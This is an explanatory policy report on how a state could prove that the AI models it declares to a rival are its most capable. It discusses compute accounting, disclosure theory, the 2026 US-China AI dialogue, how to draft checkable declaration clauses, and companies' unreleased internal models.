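# Showing that the AI models a state declares are its most capable systems

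## What a state claims when it declares its most capable AI

In a capability declaration, the declaring state tells a rival state how its own AI systems score on tests both have agreed on. The rival must decide whether to believe the declaration. Both care about the declaring state's frontier, the most capable AI that exists within that state on a given date, whether or not it has been released.

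No two states appear to exchange such declarations at present. They would matter because governments have begun to negotiate over advanced AI, and many possible agreements, such as a limit on capabilities or a warning when one side pulls far ahead, depend on each side knowing roughly how capable the other's systems are. A rival that receives a declaration may worry that everything in it is accurate but the best system is missing, because a company has trained it and not released it, the military has classified it, or the work happened at a site unknown to outsiders. Nobody has yet had to resolve that worry in practice, so the evidence comes from neighbouring fields: domestic AI law, estimates of hidden computing power, the long record of weapons declarations, and research on verifying AI agreements.

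### Models, chips and compute

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on its weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers that the developer sets by training. Training begins with random weights. A program feeds the model a piece of text, computes its prediction of what comes next, compares that with the actual text, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of these corrections, the model can write prose and computer code. Developers then train it further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that solve a set task.

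A finished model is a file. An operator runs it by loading it onto chips and sending it questions. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Searching for a hidden model's file is therefore close to hopeless.

Training leaves a much larger trace. It needs AI chips, which are processors built to do enormous numbers of multiplications side by side, and it needs thousands of them working together for weeks or months. The word compute covers all this processing, and the unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip that went on sale in 2022, performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format that developers often use for training. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 of them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and gets 40% of the peak rate out of them:

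100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

A cluster of that size, with its servers and cooling, draws roughly 150 megawatts. That is as much power as a small city uses, and it is hard but not impossible to hide.

States own many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, so that a chip with half the performance of an H100 counts as half. Drafters should notice that the count depends on how performance is measured. Nvidia's H200 equals the H100 if only arithmetic speed is counted, but it has more and faster memory, which helps when running large models.

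Some proposals for AI treaties set limits in chips and FLOP rather than capability, because people can count chips and FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of training in FLOP and check the cap by tracking chips. A capability declaration is more ambitious in one respect, because it describes what the systems can do, which is what the rival wants to know, but this also makes it harder to check.

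Claims about what the systems can do have to rest on tests. A test is a set of tasks with a rule for marking them. The score may be the share of tasks the model solves or its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Both depend on the set-up. A model that can use software tools, take several attempts and work for hours will usually outscore the same model answering once from memory. A developer can also train a model to do badly on a particular test. So even an honestly reported score shows only what the model did on that test, and the model may be capable of more.

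### Two claims in one declaration

When a state declares its most capable AI model, it claims that the model achieves a certain score. It also claims, often implicitly, that it has no better model.

A test can establish the first claim, that the declared model scores X. If the rival's experts, or a third party both sides trust, run the agreed tests on the model and get X, the matter is largely settled. The second claim, that the state has nothing more capable, also covers systems the testers have never seen. The declared model's score sets only a lower bound on the capability of the state's best system, just as measuring one man at two metres shows only that the tallest man in the country is at least that tall.

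Nuclear inspectors call a declaration correct if what it contains is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that it should contain. They have found completeness much harder to establish. A declaration can meet one standard without the other. A state might list every model it has but inflate half the scores, or report three models' scores accurately but leave out a fourth model. The fourth is an undeclared model whether the state omitted it on purpose or by mistake, and mistakes are quite likely when private companies do most of the training and their government has only a partial view of it.

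To set an upper bound on the frontier, the rival has to estimate the most capable model the declaring state could have built. That depends on how many chips the state has, how long they ran and how well its engineers use them. Suppose the best declared model scores 60 out of 100 on the agreed test, and the rival's analysts judge that the state's whole stock of chips could have produced a model scoring 80 at most. The frontier then lies between 60 and 80. Better testing makes the rival more confident in the 60 but doesn't lower the upper bound. To lower it, the rival must learn where the chips are and what they have been used for. This is done through compute accounting, which checks that all large-scale AI chips, and all the work they do, match what the state declared.

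The upper bound also rises each year, because better training methods yield a stronger model from the same chips. Developers can save compute by distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one), so a bound that assumes each state trains from scratch may be too low. Lim and Kok report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) that in September 2026 three US agencies formally accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to distill American models. China called the accusation groundless.

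### What silence tells a rival

If a state refuses to say whether it has stronger systems than those it declared, whether its rival can infer that it is hiding some depends on what the rival knows about the state. Economists have studied this kind of inference since the early 1980s.

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) consider a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it. The seller may stay silent but cannot forge the proof. Suppose quality is 20, 40, 60 or 80, with equal odds, and every seller holds a test certificate. Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth. If all sellers stayed silent, buyers would expect the average, 50, so sellers at 60 and 80 would do better by showing their certificates. The average among the remaining sellers would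 then be 30, so the seller at 40 would also disclose. Buyers would infer that a seller who still stayed silent had a product of quality 20, and so would know every product's quality without any law requiring disclosure.

The result depends heavily on buyers knowing that a certificate exists. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) drops that assumption. In its model, a company's manager may or may not have received some information, and investors cannot tell which. The same example can be extended to 200 sellers, of whom 100 never had a test. The untested products average 50, and the 100 tested sellers are split evenly, with 25 at each quality level. If the tested sellers at 20 and 40 stay silent, the silent group consists of 100 products averaging 50, 25 at 20 and 25 at 40, for an overall average of about 43. A seller at 40 therefore gains by staying silent, while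 a seller at 60 would lose by it and shows the certificate. No seller has a reason to change course, so the withholding lasts.

A hidden model is a case of the kind Dye describes. The evidence that the state might be holding back is a second model and its score, but the rival does not know whether such a model exists. The state hands over the same document whether or not it is hiding one.

States also differ from sellers in that they may not want to look good. A government might advertise its strength to deter an opponent or attract investment. It might also play down its strength to avoid provoking the other side into racing harder, or to keep an advantage in reserve. Chip controls could be a reason to do either. The US Commerce Department moved on 16 November 2026 to tighten Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, according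 to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese government might avoid declaring a startlingly high score for fear of even tighter controls, or it might declare one to show that the controls had failed. An outsider would find it hard to tell which motive was stronger.

So change the example. Everyone knows that the declaring state has a model scoring 60, because a company there sells it. Before any declaration, the rival puts the chance of a hidden model scoring 80 at one in four. The state then declares 60. What the rival should now believe depends on its view of the state's motives:

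| Rival's view of the declaring state | Chance of a hidden 80 after a declaration of 60 | Average estimate of the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| It wants to look strong | 0 | 60 |
| It could want either, with even odds | 1 in 7 | about 63 |
| It wants to look weak | 1 in 4 | 65 |

A state that wants to look strong would have shown the 80, so its silence is informative. A state that wants to look weak declares 60 in either case, and the rival ends up exactly where it started. (The middle row comes from counting cases. Out of eight such states, six have no hidden model, one hides its model and one shows it. Of the seven that declare 60, one is hiding something.)

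The bottom row is worse than anything in Dye's model, where sellers with good news disclose it and so leave fewer sellers silent. Here the good news would be that no hidden model exists, and no test result can show that. The honest state is also worse off, because its rival keeps treating a frontier of 60 as though it might be 80. The average of 65 is little help to a defence planner, because each state in the example has a frontier of either 60 or 80, and the two may call for quite different preparations.

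Both theories also leave out the chance of getting caught. A state that prefers to look weak may still declare its best model if leaks or inspections might expose it and being exposed would do the state serious harm. Verification can also help by giving an honest state a way to back up its declaration. Once both sides know that a state could open its chip records and data centres, a refusal begins to suggest that it is hiding something, as silence does for Grossman's seller. The refusal would still be weaker evidence than the seller's silence, because states have good reasons to protect other secrets in those buildings.

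### The US-China talks of 2026

The closest existing forum for capability declarations is the dialogue between the United States and China, whose companies make the world's most powerful models. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the idea in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and said afterwards that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency", Sedensky reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue, and described it as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China,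 US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chip export controls were not up for negotiation, Stanciuc noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). This is unfortunate for verification, because any upper bound on a state's AI capability has to start with its chips.

At the end of Xi's state visit that week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear what sort of incident would justify using the channel. The two governments' texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House wrote of "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese State Council wrote of AI and an exchange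 "in" November. Berkowitz also reported that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term. The published texts use different names for the technology, so agreeing on a definition of "most capable system" will take some work.

An incident alert requires much less of both parties than a declaration would. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the mechanism requires only an acknowledgement of shared vulnerabilities, not prior strategic trust. That seems right, because a government that sends an alert wants the other side to believe it, and the alert concerns one event. Even so, direct lines between the US and China have been unreliable. In 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

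Expectations for the November talks were modest and did not include an exchange of scores. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three likely topics: how to grade AI risks, which incidents to report and how fast, and how to bring AI governance into wider exchanges. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Carnegie Endowment (2026) had suggested something similar, with tests for whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. Agreement on methods would be progress, since scores mean little until both sides accept the tests, but a state can explain how it tests without revealing its results.

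The outcome of the round is unclear. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both wanted "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum was. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reported. On 24 November, a Caixin opinion piece, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next session of the dialogue as set for that month, and neither government seems to have published a record of a separate meeting. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

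Nothing made public from these meetings obliges either state to tell the other how capable its systems are, or to prove it. Washington and Beijing have begun with alerts. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had proposed to the UN Security Council in September that countries start with small agreements they could all accept, then create systems for governments to verify each other's commitments, and then set up a global alert system, as Roytburg recounts in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

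### Turning a goal into checkable claims

Researchers from both countries have started work on verification, which the diplomats skipped. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that organises dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, published a paper by Shih, Song and ten colleagues, including Lu Chuanying, Wang Dong, Jeffrey Ding and Sören Mindermann. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* asks how the goals of AI governance can become "concrete, checkable claims", and discusses three complementary ways to verify them, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The labels suggest scrutiny by people, cryptographic evidence, and measurements at chips and data centres. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) write that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both sides could accept will take more research, more testing and the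 involvement of public authorities and industry.

Starting from specific claims that can be checked suits capability declarations well. "Each side should know how advanced the other's AI is" is a goal, and no inspector could be sent to check it. "The model in this file scored 60 on this test on 1 March" is a claim that an inspector with access could check in an afternoon. A visit could also confirm or refute "This building holds 20,000 H100-equivalents". No single visit or test could confirm "We have nothing better", so a drafter who wants it in the declaration has to break it into smaller statements that an inspector could disprove if they were false.

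## Wording the claim so that it can be checked

Whoever drafts the claim "We have nothing better" has to define what counts as one system, whose systems the state answers for, what date the claim applies to, and what makes one system better than another. If the wording is loose, a state can leave out a strong model without lying, and a suspicious rival can accuse an honest state over a trivial omission.

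### What counts as one system

The obvious unit for the claim is a set of weights. A state could declare the hash of its best model's weights, a short fingerprint computed by a standard formula that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. An inspector who later received the file could use the hash to confirm that it was the declared model. But the hash can't be used to recognise a slightly modified version. If an engineer rounds the weights to save memory, or trains the model for ten more minutes, the new hash is completely different even though the model has barely changed.

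One training run also produces many sets of weights. Developers regularly save a copy, called a checkpoint, in case the hardware fails, and a long run can leave hundreds of them. They then make fine-tuned variants by training the model further for a particular customer or purpose. Listing every version would overwhelm the rival with paperwork, but listing only the one on sale would leave out some that matter. A variant with extra training on hacking exercises may be much better at cyberattacks than its parent, and so may a version that never learned to refuse harmful requests.

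A workable compromise is for the state to list families of models. A family is every set of weights that comes from one pretraining run, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. For each family, the state reports the score of the strongest member. New variants then don't need their own entries, but the state can't hide a dangerous variant by reporting only the harmless model it came from.

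The same weights can score differently with other tools or more working time. Artificial Analysis' ranking of OpenAI's models, *OpenAI:モデルの知能、性能、料金*, lists GPT-5.6 Sol three times, with 59, 58 and 56 points, because the site tested it at three levels of effort. That three-point spread is larger than the one-point gap between Sol's lowest score and the next model's score.

Teams of agents, in which many copies of a model divide up a task, can do still more. Listing every team would be hopeless because an engineer can put together a new one in an afternoon. It seems better to list the model weights and treat tools, effort and teamwork as test conditions.

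### Whose systems, and on what date

Companies own most of the strongest models, and the chips they use may be in another country. If a declaration covers only models on the state's own territory, a company could keep its best model off the list by training it on rented chips abroad. If the declaration covers only models belonging to the state's own companies, it would leave out those in a foreign firm's data centre on the state's territory, and each government might assume that the other had declared them.

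The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses both tests for the same problem. Each member had to declare the weapons it owned or possessed, and any located in a place under its jurisdiction or control. If AI declarations used both tests, some models would appear on two states' lists, which would do no harm. Subsidiaries need a separate test, such as the one in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Under that law, a developer's affiliates include any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. The declaration should also cover government agencies, unless the agreement exempts secret systems.

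A declaration also needs a reference date. New START, the US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that expired in February 2026, required each side to give figures as of 1 March and 1 September. AI models can improve a lot in six months. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). At that pace, a 27-hour time horizon in March would grow to about 86 hours by September.

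A state could also exploit a fixed date by timing its training around it. It could finish pretraining in February, report the raw model's modest score on 1 March, and begin reinforcement learning (the later stage of training, which rewards good results) on 2 March. Requiring the state to list large training runs still under way would solve most of this problem. A model deleted on 28 February is harder to deal with, so the drafter may want the list to cover every model the state held during the previous few months.

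### Better at what, and in what set-up

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning with small, unfamiliar, game-like tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% in one adapted for OpenAI's models (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the 100% score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard set-up (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026). Fable 5.2 therefore leads if both models use the standard set-up, but no model can beat Astra's score if each developer may choose its own. The United States, where both companies are based, could truthfully declare either model its best.

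A score therefore means little without the conditions behind it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, uses the word "evaluation" for the whole process of measuring performance, including the test conditions, the tasks and the grading, and a declaration should do the same. A standard set-up is fairer for ranking models, but a rival mostly wants to know what the model can do when people who know it well are using it. One way to test this is to set a limit on computing per attempt and let the developer choose the method, including any tools and any number of copies of the model. The developer must then share the method so that the rival's testers can repeat it.

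The choice of test matters at least as much, because one model may be best at biology and another at finding security holes. Analysts address this by combining the results of many tests into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, does this with item response theory, a method also used to mark exams. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so that models that were given different tests can be compared on one scale.

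Anthropic has built its own version of the index. According to *Epoch AI*, a short summary of the group's work, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 points out in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public one. That may be reasonable for a company tracking its own progress, but if rival states did the same, each would have its own index and its own ranking.

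### Would perplexity give one ranking?

OpenAI has proposed a measure that seems to avoid the need to choose tests. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki (2026) argued for comparing developers by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested it as the shared measure for limits on how far AI may exceed people, calling it the "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say who would check the numbers. If perplexity ranked all models correctly, "our most capable model" would have one clear meaning.

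Models read text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. Before each token, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on that token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For p = 1/2 the loss is 0.69, and for p = 1/10 it is 2.3. The pretraining loss is the average over a long text that the model has not seen. Perplexity is e raised to that average, and lower values of both mean better predictions. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

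The published loss figures can't yet be used to rank models from different companies. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.761 for Astra, but *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026).

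Perplexity can mislead even when two models are tested on the same text, because it is calculated per token and models split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model cuts a page into 250 tokens, with an average loss of 0.8, and another cuts it into 200 tokens, with an average loss of 1.0. Both have a total loss of 200 and so predict the page equally well, yet the first has the lower perplexity. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters fixes this. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could pretty easily make a shared test set for all the leading companies. Two rival states would find it harder, because they would have to agree on the mix of Chinese and English, and each would worry that the other had seen the text in advance.

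A deeper objection comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who replied to OpenAI on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Four older OpenAI models show how much that can matter. The losses are OpenAI's, and the capability scores come from Anthropic's index, both as 机器之心 reports them:

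| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 ranks first by perplexity but third on the index, well behind o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of o3's gain over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning. Perplexity and capability also diverge over longer periods. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), yet few people who have used both would call them equally capable.

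Kaplan also argues that a developer can make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. 机器之心 lists some ways to do this, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or training for a different objective. Customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss, so these changes need not hurt sales. Larsen and colleagues give a cruder example, a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its loss (−ln 0) and perplexity are infinite, however capable it is. They expect auditors to catch anything so blatant but worry about subtler versions. This is a problem for capability declarations because the states that most need checking are those that want to look weak.

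Perplexity on a shared text could rank raw models reasonably well, and a declaration might include it as a second figure, but it would not produce a single ranking of finished systems. The drafter still has to choose the tests, and may have to accept that the state's best model differs from test to test.

### Four ways to word the claim

Take an invented country, State A. It declares one best model, with a time horizon of 27 hours, and a stock of 5,000,000 H100-equivalents. The time horizon matches the best that METR found among public models in November 2026, and the chip figure is simply a round number. State A could put its claim in at least four ways:

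| Claim | What would refute it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "This is our best" | A second system that beats the declared one | The answer can change with the test |
| "Nothing we have exceeds score Y" | Any system that scores above Y | Y can be too high to mean anything |
| "This lists every model trained with more than Z FLOP" | One unlisted training run above Z | Strong models can fall below Z |
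| "Nothing we hold is more than N months ahead of this list" | A system too strong for N months of progress to explain | The sides may disagree about the pace of progress |

"This is our best" is the most natural wording, but probably the worst. To refute it, the rival needs comparable scores for the declared model and a model that State A is hiding. Even if the rival discovers the hidden model, State A can reply that it is only better at something else.

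A ceiling is easier to refute, because one score above it is enough. The rival might get that score from a leaked test log, without seeing the model. But how much a ceiling constrains a state depends on the test. On MMLU, an exam-style test from 2020 that was once a standard measure, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%, as the newsletter Understanding AI explains. A promise to stay below 94% would therefore not constrain a state.

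The main advantage of the list of training runs is that it can be refuted without testing any models. Records of chips, power and time could show that an undeclared run took place, even if the rival never found the model. But the FLOP threshold is an increasingly poor guide to capability. California and New York both use 10^26 FLOP in their laws on frontier AI. On 4 December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June.

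backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figures include reinforcement learning, and calls this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on tracking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. That is a fair reading, but it only partly defends the threshold, because a state could honestly list every run above 10^26 FLOP and still leave out a model near the frontier.

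Lowering Z covers more models but makes the claim harder to check, because a run above the limit then needs fewer chips. At 40% of peak speed, State A's chips together perform 2 × 10^21 FLOP per second and could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 14 hours. With 1% of the chips, the run would take 58 days. In the same time, 0.1% of them could complete a 10^25 FLOP run. The drafter also has to say which operations count. Under SB 53, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Models now generate much of the text on which other models train, and a state could keep a run under the limit by not counting the computation used to generate that text.

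The last wording, about months, comes closest to what a defence planner wants to know, and it lets State A keep some secrets. Checking it requires converting months to scores. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, three months of progress multiplies 27 hours by 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, so a hidden model breaks the promise once it passes 48 hours. METR's original estimate, in 2025, was a doubling every seven months, which would lower the limit to 36 hours. A hidden 40-hour model would therefore break the promise under the slower estimate but not the faster one.

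Expressing a gap between models in months is even harder with loss figures. Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A gap of 0.03 between two models therefore equals 16 months at the earlier rate, but a little over two at the later one. According to 机器之心, METR did not find an equally large speed-up in the capability index, so a model could be many months ahead on one measure and only a few on the other. If the agreement uses months at all, it should specify the measure and the conversion in advance, perhaps as a table of dates and scores.

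### A sample clause

The list and the ceiling cover each other's gaps fairly well. The list is easier to check against physical evidence, and the ceiling applies to strong models that took little compute. A clause for State A might combine them like this:

> (1) Annex 1 lists every model family that State A held on 1 March 2027 and that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, including pretraining, all later training, and the compute other models used to produce training data. (2) State A holds a family if its government, or any person or company under its jurisdiction or control, has the weights of any model in that family, anywhere in the world. It also holds any family whose weights anyone stores, trains or runs on its territory. (3) On 1 March 2027, no model that State A held had a time horizon above 32 hours under the conditions in Annex 2, regardless of its training compute. Annex 2 sets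 the tasks, the scoring, the permitted tools and the maximum compute per attempt, whether one copy of the model works alone or many work together. (4) Annex 3 lists every training run that was under way on that date and had used more than 10^25 FLOP. (5) State A will correct any error within 14 days of finding it and will issue a new declaration each month.

The ceiling is a time horizon of 32 hours, although the best model scores 27, because time horizons are estimates and a second round of testing may well give a higher figure. At the pace METR has measured, ordinary progress would close that five-hour gap in about four weeks, so the clause calls for monthly declarations.

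Government lawyers will probably want to add "to the best of State A's knowledge". The rival should resist this, because finding an unlisted model would no longer be enough to prove the declaration false. The rival would also have to prove that officials knew about the model. Honest mistakes need some protection, but paragraph 5 already provides it through the right to correct errors. The drafter could add a penalty for errors that the rival finds first.

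Paragraph 2 is broad on purpose. It covers foreign models that anyone can download, which will add some uninteresting entries to the annex, and models that State A obtained without training them.

### Four things to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the job of checking such claims into four parts. Their framework covers any rule about AI models, data or code. Applied to State A, an inspector would have to confirm that:

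1. State A produced the listed models, and their outputs, in the way it described.
2. The listed models have the properties it stated, such as a time horizon of 27 hours.
3. The chips in its known data centres did no undeclared work.
4. It has no hidden data centres, and no large scattered collections of chips that could do the same job.

The first two checks test whether the declaration is correct, and the last two use compute accounting to test whether it is complete. Even a modest-sounding claim needs all four. For instance, one of the example rules in Baker and colleagues would require a model a developer shares to outperform the developer's other models. This is the claim "This is our best" applied to a single company, and testing only the listed models could not confirm it.

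Baker and colleagues caution that even if inspectors can prove that a model used fewer than X operations or scored below Y, someone still has to show that X and Y are closely related to the danger. McCandlish's figures make that harder to show for X. Baker and colleagues' framework also covers only large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of AI chips running for several months. A 10^25 run, at 5,000 H100s for 58 days, is close to the lower edge of that range, and a 10^24 run could use 500 chips over the same period and fall outside it.

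Stolen models are even harder to check, because a state that copies a rival's weights has no training run to declare and needs only enough chips to run the model. Paragraph 2 of the sample clause would require the state to list the stolen model, but few governments would admit the theft in a declaration addressed to that rival.

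## Unreleased models inside companies

The sample clause makes State A responsible for every model its companies hold, but a government often learns of a new model when customers do, weeks or months after the company's staff began using it. State A's officials therefore have to find out which models its companies have before they can report them to a rival state.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published an early study of internal deployment, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). It defines the term as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. A state's declaration needs a slightly wider definition, such as the one in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), which also counts released models that run inside the company with extra capabilities, wider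 access or weaker safety filters. Outsiders know these models by name but have never used them at their full capability.

### Why companies hold models back

The most common reason companies have unreleased models is testing. GPT-4 spent roughly six months inside OpenAI before its launch in March 2023. Staff who use a model may also find faults that formal tests miss. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure, so the company suspended access and built new tests.

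Sometimes a company judges a model too dangerous to sell. Anthropic's Mythos Preview can find and exploit unknown security holes by itself. In April 2026 the company gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners, because a wide release would have helped people attack major operating systems and browsers. A company may also keep a very large model unreleased because it is too expensive for most customers, but still run it for a few hundred researchers or use its answers to train a cheaper model.

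A company may keep a strong model unreleased because it helps build the next one, and this is the reason that should worry a rival most. Stix and colleagues argue that AI researchers are the scarcest labour in an AI company, and that a company able to automate their work could gain far more from that than from selling access to the model. Selling access would also give competitors the same help. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's staff reported being four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview. Self-reported productivity is weak evidence, but a company that believes the figure has a good reason to keep the model to itself. Testing delays a release by weeks or months, whereas a company that wants a model for its own research may never release it.

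### How far ahead internal models are

OpenAI has repeatedly advertised what its internal models can do. In February 2026, its *Our First Proof submissions* presented an internal model's attempts at ten research-level mathematics problems. On 1 August, its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credited ten new results to an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about five weeks later, the same week Axios published *AI is changing math* (2026).

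The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error had spoiled one argument and a construction that two other papers relied on. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) confirms that OpenAI had not released the model. The company therefore already had another model with results worth publicising a month after Astra went on sale. A rival that read the manuscripts would learn that the model existed and was very good at mathematics, but would not know its score on any agreed test.

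Dates are known for a handful of models. Most come from Delaney and colleagues, and the one for Voice Engine, which imitates voices, comes from Stix and colleagues:

| Model | Time inside the company | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Voice Engine | More than a year | OpenAI made it public in early 2024 |
| GPT-4 | About six months | Public release |
| GPT-5 | At least three weeks | Public release |
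| Mythos Preview | At least six weeks | Release to selected partners |
| GPT-6 Astra | At least five weeks | Public release |

These figures are a poor sample. Several are minimums because they are measured from the earliest date the company disclosed, which for GPT-5 is when METR's testers got access. The table also leaves out any model that a company never mentioned, and a rival most wants to know about those models.

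One review of several companies suggests that their internal models have a fairly short lead over publicly documented ones. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave testers access to their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, an automated summary, adds that none was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models on 19 May. If that is right, outsiders could read about models of similar capability within two or three months. They could not necessarily use them, because "publicly documented" would include Mythos Preview. METR also had only the companies' word that the models they provided were their most capable.

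The lead may have grown since then. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only the public models could explain the data as a single jump at Mythos followed by normal progress, but that this explanation no longer fits once the internal models are included. But outside estimates cited in Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put Mythos on the existing trend of Epoch AI's public index. Anthropic's faster trend comes from its own, largely internal version of that index, so an outsider has some reason to discount it.

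### What a six-month lead would mean

At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues measured, a model m months ahead of State A's declared 27 hours would have a horizon of

27 × 2^(m/3.6) hours.

For six months this gives 27 × 3.17, or about 86 hours. In eight-hour days, the tasks that the model completes half the time would grow from about three and a half days of skilled work to almost eleven. The result depends heavily on both the lead and the pace:

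| Lead over the declared model | Horizon if it doubles every 3.6 months | Horizon if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 31 hours | 29 hours |
| 6 weeks | 35 hours | 31 hours |
| 3 months | 48 hours | 36 hours |
| 6 months | 86 hours | 49 hours |
| 12 months | 272 hours | 89 hours |

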